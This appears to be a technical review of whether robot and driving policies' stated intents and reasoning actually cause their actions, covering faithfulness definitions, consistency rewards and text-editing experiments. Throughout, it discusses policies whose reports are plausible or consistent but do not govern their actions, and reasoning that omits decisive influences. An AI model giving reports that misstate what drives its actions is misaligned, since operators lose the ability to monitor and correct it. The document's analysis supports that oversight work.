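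In a simulated benchmark of 24 tabletop tasks, DIAL succeeded in 70.2% of trials, compared with 55.0% for the best earlier method. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared DIAL with other policies using a tenth of the demonstrations. An ordinary policy fine-tuned with the same vision-language model succeeded in 30.6% of trials. Three variants that also learned to predict future features, but let the instruction reach the action module without passing through the prediction, scored between 47.2% and 51.9%. DIAL scored 58.3%. Learning to predict the future brought most of the improvement, and making the instruction pass through the prediction probably added the rest.

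A test on a humanoid robot gives better evidence that x carries the goal. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DIAL on recordings with one object at a time, then put a bowl and a banana on the table together. They report that DIAL picked up the object named in the instruction, while the other policies largely stopped following instructions. DIAL's instruction can affect the arm only through x, so x must have carried the choice of object. Success with only a banana on the table would be much weaker evidence, because the action module could locate the banana from its own visual input.

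Nobody can read that choice directly from x. Chen and colleagues display the predicted vectors as colours, and the maps resemble those of the true future frame, especially around the object and its destination. They don't report replacing x with the prediction for a different instruction, a test that would show whether the arm follows the prediction.

### IntentVLA: using recent frames to keep the same goal

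INDI and DIAL both compute the intent from the current image at every query. If the image fits two objectives, the new intent can differ from the previous one. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In one of its tasks, a robot moves bread from a plate to a skillet and later back to the plate. The two trips look almost the same while the bread is in the gripper.

Suppose the policy chooses among the plausible continuations independently each time it generates a chunk. The probability that two successive chunks follow different continuations is

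P_switch = 1 − Σ_z p₁(z) · p₂(z),

where p₁(z) and p₂(z) are the probabilities of continuation z at the two moments. With two equally likely continuations, P_switch is 50%, and with four it is 75%. If other evidence makes one of the two continuations 95% likely both times, it falls to 9.5%.

IntentVLA takes this evidence from the previous 16 camera frames, which cover about half a second. A fixed vision network designed for 3D geometry turns each frame into five vectors. The policy combines these vectors with its features for the current image and instruction, adds a summary vector, and generates the chunk from the result.

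Unlike INDI, it is trained without a teacher or intent labels, using only the usual action loss. Lian and colleagues call the combined representation a short-horizon intent, but it is trained only to help predict the next commands. Half a second of video mainly shows which way the arm is moving, so the representation may encode something closer to "keep going this way" than "put the bread on the plate".

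To test the policy, Lian and colleagues built AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated tasks in which similar images require different actions. They checked the similarity by using features from a vision-language model to find the five nearest matches for each ambiguous image. On average, 49.7% of the matches had a different intent. The table gives success rates in percent for a policy that receives only the current frame, the same policy with four frames sampled from the last 16, and IntentVLA.

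| What the current frame leaves open | Tasks | Current frame | Four sampled frames | IntentVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the object is on its way out or back | 4 | 6.0 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| Where the object came from | 3 | 15.7 | 47.3 | 74.7 |
| Which arm is handing over to the other | 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| Which goal an earlier cue selected | 3 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 31.3 |
| All tasks | 12 | 9.0 | 28.1 | 45.8 |

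Recent frames clearly help, though IntentVLA still fails more than half of the time. A history of 24 frames seems to work just as well as one of 16, with average success rates over the 12 tasks of about 46.2% and 45.8%. Lian and colleagues conclude that 16 frames work best, but they compare the 45.8% with a figure of 43.7% for 24 frames, which averages over the four groups instead of the tasks.

Lian and colleagues also compared the commands that two successive chunks give for the same moment. The mean squared difference was 0.181 for IntentVLA and 0.219 for the policy with four sampled frames. A program could calculate this difference while a robot is running and warn an operator when the policy seems to be switching between goals, but it couldn't identify those goals.

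In a test on real robot arms, the task was to put four snacks into a bag. IntentVLA bagged an average of 1.86 snacks per trial, compared with 1.20 for the policy that received only the current frame. Lian and colleagues don't claim that their method helps with events outside the recent window. If a person gave the robot a cue a minute before it had to act, the policy would need another kind of memory.

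### Whether decoded words inherit the latent's role

A separate decoder can make a latent intent readable. Lee and colleagues froze a policy trained with INDI and trained a decoder to turn the policy's intent vectors into the teacher's sentences. They scored the results with F1, which is 1 when a sentence contains exactly the right words and 0 when it contains none of them. The decoder scored 0.69 for objects and 0.43 for verbs describing a change, so it identified objects more accurately than it described what would happen to them. Because the policy was never trained to produce these sentences, they are post-hoc explanations, even though the vectors they come from were trained to represent intent.

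*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* takes a different approach to making a latent usable outside the network that produced it. The policy produces a short series of vectors, and a second copy of the policy, whose parameters are a running average of the first's, has to predict the correct action from those vectors. This test shows that the vectors are useful to more than one exact set of parameters, but two networks this similar could share a code that a person can't interpret.

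Suppose a latent h controls much of the movement, and a decoder turns h into the sentence "pick up the bowl". Then h causes both the sentence and the movement, but the sentence has no effect on the arm. If an operator changes "bowl" to "spoon", the arm moves as before, whereas RT-H's actions followed the phrases that people typed. To steer the arm with words, the operator would need another network that translates her sentence back into h.

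The sentence can still be good evidence of what the robot is doing, but only if it depends on the same parts of h as the movement does. In INDI, the word decoder reads the projection P(h), while the action layers read h itself. One part of h might encode the target's name and another its position. If the two always agree in the recordings, a decoder that reads only the name scores perfectly. If h later encodes the spoon's position instead of the bowl's, the arm reaches for the spoon while the decoder still outputs "bowl". LM-X has a similar gap between the plan it displays and what its action module receives.

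The movement also depends on more than h. One of INDI's readouts uses the policy's predicted outcome to look up a matching image. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intent with one from another task, this readout retrieved the other task's outcome in 78.6% of cases and the original outcome in only 0.1%. But when they injected a different objective in the closed-loop experiment, the robot completed its original task 45.2% of the time. The edits to the network differed between the two experiments, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a readout can switch almost entirely to a new objective while the arm often continues with the old one.

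A tighter bottleneck would strengthen the case for trusting decoded words. If the movement depended only on the latent, and the words captured every difference in the latent that matters for the movement, then the words would predict the movement as well as the latent does. DIAL comes closer to the first condition than INDI because its instruction reaches the arm only through the latent, but its action module still sees the image. A short sentence is unlikely to meet the second condition, since it can't specify 64 vectors, but it might still capture a coarse choice, such as bowl or spoon. Researchers could check this by editing the latent in a scene with both objects, then comparing the decoded sentence with the object the robot reaches for in the same episode.

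## What makes a reported intent faithful

If the decoded sentence and the robot's choice of object changed together in such a test, an operator would have good reason to trust the sentence. But typing a different sentence would still not change the arm's movement, which makes the report unfaithful by some definitions. Papers use "faithful" in several incompatible ways.

### Five properties of a report

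Suppose a bowl and a spoon lie on a table, and a robot reports "pick up the bowl" as its arm starts to move. The report can have any of these properties without having all of them:

| Property | What it means | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A reader finds the report convincing | The report and the reader's expectations |
| True of the scene | What the report says about the surroundings is correct | The report and the image |
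| Consistent | The action is one that the report calls for | The report and the action |
| Functional | Producing the report improves task performance | Success with and without the report |
| Faithful | The report reflects the process that actually produces the action | The report and the computation |

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they don't know how the model reached its decision, and if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with human-written labels has the same weakness, since the labels record what people think the model ought to do. By this standard, Wulff and colleagues' text scores don't measure faithfulness.

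Better performance by people who read a model's explanations isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't reflect the model's reasoning. Similarly, an operator could work better with a robot's reports without learning anything true about how it chooses its movements.

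Some researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it describes the image accurately. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues) shows that a vision-language model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly, or describe it correctly and then reason to a wrong answer. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman, 2026) uses "behavioral faithfulness" for reasoning whose steps are grounded in the current image, and also tests whether behaviour changes when the visual evidence changes. That test can't distinguish a robot that acts on its text from one that acts directly on the image and also describes it well.

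A policy can easily make its report consistent by choosing an action first and then describing it, but that report isn't functional because it didn't influence the action. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), which proposed that written driving reasoning is a byproduct, found that removing the reasoning barely changed planning scores. This suggests that the reasoning had little influence on planning, although different decisions can produce similar scores. A report can also influence the action and make it worse, as LM-X's event input did on the microwave task.

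### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

The developers of Pinocchio, a 2026 model that checks a driving policy's reasoning for inconsistencies, treat the reasoning as a graph. Their driving policy receives an image o and writes a description of the scene z₁, a justification z₂ and a named manoeuvre z₃, such as "yield" with "lane keeping". It then outputs a, a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. Five links connect these steps. For a link from u to v, R(u, v) is 1 if v fits u and 0 if it doesn't. Behavioural consistency is the product

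F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a).

The last link compares the justification directly with the path, in case the manoeuvre's name is too vague to reveal a mismatch. A single mismatch makes F zero. If each link held in 95% of scenes, independently of the others, the chain would hold in about 77% (0.95⁵).

In a mechanistically faithful policy, overwriting a step should change the path to match. For example, if someone replaces whatever the policy would have written in the third step with "stop" and leaves the image unchanged, the path should bring the car to a stop. In the notation of causal inference, this intervention is do(z₃ = "stop").

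Pinocchio's developers state that consistency is a necessary but not a sufficient condition for mechanistic faithfulness. The argument for "necessary" is short:

1. Suppose that, whatever text stands at a step, the policy goes on to produce what that text calls for.
2. Overwriting a step with the words it already contains changes nothing.
3. An ordinary run is therefore a special case of an overwritten one, so every later step fits the text before it and F equals 1.

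The link from the image to the scene description works the same way, except that the image is changed instead of the text. Real policies make occasional errors, so the developers ask only that each link hold with probability at least 1 − ε, for a small tolerance ε.

The converse fails because ordinary runs contain only the text that the policy itself generated. A policy could compute both its text and its path directly from the image, and do both well. Each link would then hold in every scene, and F would always be 1. But if someone replaced its text with "stop" while the road was clear, the car would drive on, because the path doesn't depend on the text.

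The first half of the argument, that faithfulness requires consistency, also relies on a strict definition of faithfulness. If any effect of the text on the action were enough, a policy that always did the opposite of what it wrote would count as faithful. Its actions would respond strongly to every edit of the text, even though they never matched its reports.

### Two policies with the same record

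Consistency between reports and actions can hide differences between policies, as a constructed example with invented numbers shows. Two policies each control a gripper in the same 100 scenes and report "grasp" every time. Each closes its gripper in 95 scenes and opens it in the other 5. A researcher then restores the scenes, replaces "grasp" with "release" in each report, and lets each policy act again.

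| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Action matches the policy's own report | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Gripper opens after "grasp" | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Gripper opens after "release" | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Effect of the edit | 85 points | 0 points |

The effect is the difference between two probabilities:

P(open | do(z = "release")) − P(open | do(z = "grasp")).

Nobody could distinguish the policies using a log of ordinary runs, however long. The difference matters when a person tries to intervene, because typing "release" would usually make Policy A let go of the bowl but would have no effect on Policy B.

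Real driving models show a similar split between consistency and influence. Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA went in its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one benchmark, but changing the meaning of its text barely changed its path. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes on another benchmark, but its path changed more after such edits. Consistency and influence therefore need to be measured separately.

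Duan and colleagues measure what they call action faithfulness by forcing a policy to act after only the first few steps of its reasoning and calculating how far that action is from the one it produces after all the steps. A large distance suggests that the later steps matter, but it shows only that the action changes when the text is shortened, not that the action follows the text's meaning. A policy that moved erratically whenever its text was cut short would also score well.

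### A gauge that drives nothing

Policy B's reports may still be faithful. Pushing a speedometer's needle doesn't slow the car, but the reading is accurate because the turning wheels determine both it and the car's speed. A report from a separate output head can work the same way if the internal state that selects the movement also produces the words.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes four ways to connect an instruction, a written chain of reasoning and an answer. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. With a common cause, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer. In a full connection, the answer depends on both the instruction and the reasoning. In isolation, the answer depends on neither. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses the same four structures and describes the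 written chain in the common-cause structure as closer to an explanation of the model's hidden belief than to reasoning. An operator reading a report of intent might want exactly that kind of explanation.

A researcher should test such a report by editing the policy's internal state, as with a decoded latent intent, rather than the words. If the words and the movement then change together, the report reflects the process behind the action without being part of it, so it is faithful in the broad sense but not mechanistically.

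A reported intent is only as reliable as its connection to what the policy is doing. If the policy learned to report its intent from ordinary demonstrations, that connection could fail when the robot meets an unfamiliar object, and 95 matches in 100 familiar scenes wouldn't rule this out. The error could also be hard to notice, just as a speedometer reads too low after larger tyres are fitted, although its needle still moves smoothly.

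### A decoder that also sees the image

The strict causal chain requires the action to depend on the image only through the report:

p(a | z, o) = p(a | z).

Almost no robot policy could work if its action decoder received only the reported intent. "Pick up the bowl" doesn't specify where the bowl is, so the decoder would have to grasp blindly. Even π0.5, which withholds the instruction from its action expert, gives the expert images from most of the cameras.

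Hiding information from the decoder is also difficult. *CASE* (2026) describes a training method for language models that uses a mask to stop the answer from attending directly to the instruction. But the answer still reads the hidden states of the reasoning tokens, which may already contain information about the instruction. Deleting the instruction and giving the model only the written words would hide it more completely. Policies such as LM-X, whose action module reads the hidden states behind a report, have the same problem.

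A more sensible requirement applies only to the choice that the report is meant to describe. If a bowl and a spoon are both within reach, changing "bowl" to "spoon" in the report should change which object the arm goes to. The image can determine the wrist angle and grip width, because the report doesn't describe them.

### A true report that leaves out the decisive factor

A report can pass every check so far and still omit the reason for the robot's choice. Suppose the robot reports "pick up the bowl", picks up the bowl, and switches to the spoon when someone edits the sentence. It chose the bowl only because the bowl has a red sticker, as did many of the objects that demonstrators picked up. An operator who relied on the report would be surprised when the robot later picked up a red mug.

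Language model researchers have argued over similar omissions. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changes the model's answer, the test counts the written reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) ran this test on three small models and found that it labelled the reasoning unfaithful in at least 80% of cases where the hint changed the answer.

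Zaman and Srivastava object that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text must leave out most of what a large network computes, but what it includes can still be accurate. When they sampled one model's reasoning 16 times per question, the probability that at least one sample mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They also found that part of a hint's effect on the answer can pass through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

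Their argument is sound under the definition, but an operator reads only one report rather than sixteen. Repeated sampling also barely helped when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked by black squares, so some influences may stay hidden no matter how often the model is asked. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that uses a separate term, monitorability, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors.

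A robot's report "pick up the bowl" is faithful because the robot has that objective, even though the report doesn't explain why the robot chose the bowl. Adding "because it is dirty" would make the report false if the robot actually chose the bowl because of a sticker.

### Whether a report has to cause the action

The best argument for requiring causation is that people want to use reports to correct robots. *When Reasoning Helps Action* separates correctability, whether someone can detect and fix faulty reasoning, from actionability, whether the action then changes as intended. Fixing the text of a policy like Policy B would improve the report, but the robot would still make the same mistake.

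Training pressure is another reason to test whether editing the reported intent changes the robot's action, and not only whether the two agree. If developers reward agreement, a policy can earn the reward by describing its movements more accurately after it has effectively chosen them. Agreement would then rise even though the text had no more influence on the movements than before. It is harder to pass the editing test this way.

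Apart from the speedometer counterexample, a practical objection is that edited reports can create situations that never occur in training, such as a gripper hovering over a bowl while the text reads "release". A policy that ignores the text in such a case may be responding sensibly to an error. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing edits that fit the scene, such as changing "bowl" to "spoon" when both are present.

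A report can affect a policy's actions and still not be faithful. The policy may react to the length of the text or to the mere presence of words, in which case its movements depend on the report but not on what a reader understands from it. For a report to be faithful, an edit that changes its meaning must change the action to match, and a paraphrase should leave the action roughly as it was.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, because it is an approximation that leaves out information. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than grading it pass or fail. For example, a robot might reliably report which object it will pick up but not where it will put it.

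How strongly a report must influence the robot's action should depend on how people will use it. People who want to steer a robot by editing its reported intent need the text to control the action. If they only need a warning in time to press the stop button, a report that reliably predicts the action could be enough, provided that researchers have tested it in unfamiliar scenes and by changing the robot's internal state. For either use, it is not enough that the report matches the action in ordinary runs.

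### Training a driving policy for consistency

Pinocchio begins with a human comparison of 200 driving samples. For each one, it compares Alpamayo-1.5's explanation with the one the same model gave before reinforcement learning, recording whether the explanation changed and whether it was better or worse. It separately checks which model predicted the more accurate path. More accurate paths didn't reliably come with better explanations. This casts doubt on the assumption that training a policy to drive well will also improve its reasoning, though it doesn't show whether either model used its explanation to predict the path.

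They then built Pinocchio to estimate the probability that each of the five links is consistent. They trained it on 40,000 driving records in four equal groups: reasoning written by Gemini, a policy's own output, records with one part swapped for the same part of another record, and records in which Gemini had planted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every link. On a pilot set of 100 records, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies here, because people can judge whether a justification fits a path but not whether it produced the path.

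In the graph, the second link runs from the written scene description to the justification, but Gemini's instructions are to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. The labels therefore don't directly test whether the justification follows from what the policy wrote about the scene.

On 250 new records, Pinocchio had a balanced accuracy of 87%, which averages its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent links. The developers used its estimates as a reward while they trained a driving policy on about 100,000 scenarios:

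r = −(trajectory error) + Σ log P(link is consistent) + r_format.

The trajectory error is the average distance between the policy's path and the expert's, and r_format rewards output in the required structure. Because of the logarithm, one bad link sharply lowers the middle term. The term is −0.53 if all five links have a probability of 0.9, but −5.03 if one of them falls to 0.01.

The developers compared this policy with others that started from the same checkpoint but received different rewards. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, but all the training data came from the United States. Gemini judged the consistency.

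| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error | All links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasoning close to the reference text | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Text that makes the policy's own path more likely | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Paths that become less likely with swapped text | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio's consistency estimates | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

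The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the rows for reference text and accurate paths. On American scenarios, the lead over the reference-text policy was 2.4 points. Training with Pinocchio did especially well on the two links that end in the path, while the reference-text policy did better on the two that depend on the image. Pinocchio's trajectory error was about 4% higher than with the reward for accurate paths only.

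The comparison favours Pinocchio to some extent, because Gemini supplied the labels for its training and then judged the results. The final policy learned from a model that imitates Gemini's judgments. The reference-text policy learned from a different judge, which may explain part of its 4-point deficit.

Rewarding only the accuracy of the path still raised its consistency with the text by almost 16 points. This may be because the path moved closer to what a good driver would do in the scene, which the text already described. Consistency can rise this way even if the text has no influence on the path.

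The reward with swapped text comes closest to training the policy's text to cause its path. It replaces the policy's reasoning with text for a different manoeuvre and favours paths that the swap makes less likely, much as INDI's margin loss does with a wrong latent intent. Its consistency score was about the same as that of the reward for accurate paths alone, but that score is measured without replacing the text, so it couldn't detect whether the policy had learned to use its text more.

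In a final test, the developers used Gemini to add one hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 German driving scenes. Gemini then compared each policy's responses to the original and altered scenes. The next table shows how often responses received full marks.

| Policy | Text responds to the hazard | Path responds | Both respond and agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
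| Trained on reference text | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is the ratio of 7.6% to 4.6%. There were so few scenes that these percentages correspond to five successes and three, a difference chance could easily produce. The difference in how often the path responded is larger, at about 21 scenes against 10.

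The policy trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but its written reasoning correctly identified the hazard and stated a suitable response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted properly to something that its written reasoning missed or described poorly. The developers acknowledge that even a fully consistent policy may compute its actions without using its written reasoning.

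## Experiments on whether actions follow the stated intent

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether policies act on their written reasoning, with very different results. When researchers insert text about a pedestrian in the vehicle's lane, the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 brakes, but another driving model, ORION, speeds up slightly. A robot arm controlled by the policy DeepThinkVLA completes about as many tasks when researchers replace the policy's reasoning with gibberish.

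In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues corrected the text of two policies, Alpamayo-1.5 and DeepThinkVLA, while the policies were running. With corrected text, Alpamayo-1.5 had fewer collisions in difficult driving scenes, but DeepThinkVLA's success rate stayed the same.

### How DeepThinkVLA learns to reason

In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to make a policy's text affect its actions. They argue that a policy trained only on demonstrations learns to write in the style of its labels without acting on what it writes, so they train theirs in two stages.

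In the first stage, the policy imitates demonstrations with reasoning text. A large vision-language model wrote the text for frames in which the gripper opens or closes, and a smaller model filled in the frames between. In the second stage, the policy practises in simulation and receives the reward

R = α_s · (1 if the task succeeds) + α_f · (1 if the text has the right format).

No part of this reward depends on what the text means. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score called the advantage:

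advantage = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, α_s is 1, and the format is always correct. The successful attempts have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes both the words and the movements from the successful attempts more likely. If the policy wrote "release the bowl" while closing its gripper, and the attempt succeeded anyway, training would reinforce both the sentence and the movement that contradicts it.

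Yin and colleagues tested whether the second stage works by altering the simulation's dynamics and measuring how far success fell. It fell by 32.0 points for the policy trained only on demonstrations and by 31.6 for π0-FAST, a related policy that writes no reasoning. After the second stage, it fell by 24.4 points, or 27.7 when the researchers hid the text. They conclude that practice made the text a working part of the policy.

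These numbers support a weaker conclusion, that reading the text accounted for less than half of the gain. The second stage reduced the drop by 7.6 points, and 4.3 points of that reduction remained when the policy couldn't read its text. Hiding the text also doesn't show whether the policy responds to the meaning of the words or only to their presence.

### Correcting the text while the policy writes it

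Karnik and colleagues developed TRUST, a separate model that estimates whether a policy's reasoning is correct. To train it, they had each policy write six texts about each scene and kept the scenes where the texts contradicted one another. A vision-language model then judged whether each text described the scene accurately and proposed suitable behaviour. This gave them about 49,000 labelled texts for driving and 47,000 for the robot arm.

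Given the observation o and the part of the text written so far, TRUST estimates

V = P(the finished text will be correct | o, text so far).

It updates this estimate after every token. When V falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the policy's ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(β · (g(w) − ḡ)).

Here, p(w) is the policy's probability for token w, and g(w) is TRUST's estimate of the log-odds that the text will be correct if w comes next. The average of g over the ten tokens is ḡ, and β sets the strength of the correction.

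For example, suppose the text so far is "the gripper is" and the only two candidates for the next word are "holding", with probability 0.6, and "above", with probability 0.4. If TRUST gives them log-odds of −0.1 and 0.1 and β is 10, their new weights are 0.6 · e⁻¹ ≈ 0.22 and 0.4 · e¹ ≈ 1.09. The probability of "above" rises from 40% to 83%.

TRUST changes only the text. The policy keeps the same parameters and generates its movement from the new text as usual, so a consistent change in behaviour must come from the change in text.

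The corrections worked well, as judged by Claude Opus 5. The share of correct driving texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. For DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct claims about what it should do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated fewer driving texts correct, but the share still rose from 67.8% to 79.5% on 100 scenes.

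### What the gripper does after "grasp" or "release"

Karnik and colleagues then ran DeepThinkVLA in 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with altered textures, lighting and surrounding objects. It succeeded in 78.86% of episodes with its own text and 78.26% with corrected text. Correcting the text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the text had some effect on the arm, but correcting it did not raise the success rate.

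The researchers also compared the text with the movement of the robot's fingers. DeepThinkVLA writes new text before each chunk of ten steps, and 81% of its texts contained an intent to grasp or release. For each of these texts, the researchers checked whether the gap between the fingers changed by more than 2 millimetres during the next chunk.

| Finger movement in the next ten steps | Policy's own text | Corrected text |
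|---|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| No movement beyond 2 mm | 76.1% | 75.6% |

With corrected text, the robot's movements matched the stated intent more often, but its fingers moved about as often as before and it did not complete more tasks. TRUST may mostly have brought the text closer to what the arm was going to do anyway. As with the consistency rewards in the Pinocchio study, text and action can agree more without the text gaining any control over the action.

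### Whether ten steps are long enough

The ten-step window may be too short for the robot's actions to show its stated intent. LIBERO-Plus allows 220 to 620 steps per episode, depending on the tasks, so a robot that has just written "grasp the bowl" may need several more action chunks to reach the bowl.

Only 9.0% of DeepThinkVLA's statements come just before a matching finger movement, and 76.1% come before no finger movement. This is weak evidence that it ignores its stated intent, because a robot that does exactly what it says can produce similar figures. Suppose a robot states the same intent before every action chunk, takes nine chunks to reach the bowl, and closes its fingers in the tenth. Then 10% of its statements come just before a matching movement, and the other 90% come before no finger movement.

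Movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain, because a short window can miss a later movement but can't make an opening gripper look like a closing one. The robot in this example never opens its fingers when it intends to grasp, but when DeepThinkVLA's fingers moved, they went in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time.

The counting rule also favours the policy. When the policy writes "grasp", the movement counts as following the intent if the fingers are at least 2 millimetres closer together than at the start at any moment in the chunk. It counts as opposite only if the fingers stay at least 2 millimetres wider apart than at the start for the whole chunk.

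A better objection is that the keyword search Karnik and colleagues used to find intents can match a word that refers to a later step. If a text reads "pick up the bowl, then release it in the drawer", the gripper should close before it releases anything. Such texts might partly explain why, after release intents, the gripper closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in only 8.7%. Karnik and colleagues don't report how often they occur. The 37.5% figure is still better evidence against DeepThinkVLA than the 9.0%, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

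### Replacing DeepThinkVLA's text

In a more direct test, which doesn't depend on the window or the keywords, the researchers replaced the policy's text and let the policy act on the replacement. They used the same 100 episodes each time. Some replacements reversed one kind of claim, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and left the rest unchanged.

| Text given to the policy | Tasks completed | Gripper command differs from original run |
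|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 86% | 0.0% |
| Correct text | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names altered | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Stated action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

The differences in success are too small to distinguish from chance, and 100 episodes are too few to reliably detect an effect of up to about 10 points. But a policy that followed its text would show a much larger effect, because a robot that opened its gripper whenever it should close it would drop nearly everything. With its stated action reversed, DeepThinkVLA still completed 91% of its tasks.

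The text has some influence on the gripper commands, which differed from the original run in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, although some of this difference may come from the two runs gradually drifting apart. But reversing the stated action changed fewer commands than gibberish did, and none of the replacements measurably changed how closely the gripper approached the target object. Other studies of corrupted reasoning text also indicate that a policy may react to some parts of its text and ignore others.

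These results don't strictly contradict those of Yin and colleagues, who found that reading the text added 3.3 points under altered dynamics. An effect that small would not be detectable in 100 episodes. Both findings could be true if the text helps DeepThinkVLA slightly in ways unrelated to what a person would understand from it. Even then, an operator who read "release" on a screen would learn little about what the gripper was about to do.

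### Corrected text and braking in Alpamayo-1.5

Alpamayo-1.5 gave more encouraging results. In one scene, the car faced a yellow arrow for its left turn, but the model's stated intent was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this text with an instruction to stop, the predicted path slowed toward the stop line. The average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

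The next test of TRUST used 888 simulated clips, with a focus on 300 hard ones in which the uncorrected policy had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. In the Best-of-4 baseline, the policy wrote four complete texts and acted on the one TRUST rated highest. This took about as long as correcting a single text.

| Result | Own text | Best-of-4 | Corrected by TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
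| Collisions, hard clips | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Near misses, hard clips | 5.00% | 3.67% | 6.00% |
| Largest distance from recorded path, hard clips | 67.33 m | 61.67 m | 59.56 m |
| Collisions, all clips | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |

Collisions on the hard clips fell from 46 to 32, a reduction of 30.4%. Over all 888 clips, they fell only from 144 to 136, so collisions on the other 588 clips rose from 98 to 104. That increase may be due to chance, but the safety benefit is limited to the hard clips.

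The researchers chose the hard clips from those in which the uncorrected policy had done badly, which may exaggerate the improvement. Some of those clips may have been unlucky runs, and a second run would probably have looked better without any correction. This could explain part of the improvement in distance. It explains the collisions less well, because Best-of-4 benefited from the same selection and still had 46.

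The researchers checked whether the car's actions matched its text by searching the text for words such as "stop" and "yield" and measuring the car's speed over the following second. On the hard clips, the number of braking statements rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed change after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second.

It is unclear whether these totals add up every statement or are averages per clip. If they add up every statement, the car slowed by an average of about 0.003 metres per second with its own text and 0.004 with corrected text, too little for a passenger to notice. If they are averages per clip, the car slowed by roughly 1 metre per second after each statement, which would be a real response. The text had some effect, since the car exceeded the recorded speed by an average of 2.27 metres per second with corrected text, down from 2.57, but these averages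 don't show how closely the car followed individual statements.

### Replacing the text of driving models

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *VLADriveBench*, inserting the same prepared sentences at every step of a drive. They tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5 in the driving simulator CARLA. On an empty road, no obstacle can explain why a car brakes, so any difference comes from the text.

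In a control test, removing each model's own text and reinserting it with the same procedure left the predicted paths essentially unchanged, which shows that the procedure itself doesn't disturb the model. The table shows how far the inserted text moved the car's predicted position three seconds ahead for ORION and two seconds ahead for the Alpamayo models.

| Inserted text | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
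|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate because the road is clear | +0.172 m | +0.051 m | +0.083 m |
| Stop because a pedestrian blocks the lane | +0.187 m | −0.043 m | −0.346 m |

Both Alpamayo models responded in the right direction. Differences that look small add up as the car keeps driving. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo-1.5 was 14.9 metres behind its normal position when its text described a pedestrian, and 20.1 metres behind when the text described a stationary car.

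The paper describes Alpamayo-R1's effects as three to five times weaker than Alpamayo-1.5's. The average distances suggest a wider range, from 1.6 times smaller for the acceleration text to about eight times smaller for the pedestrian text.

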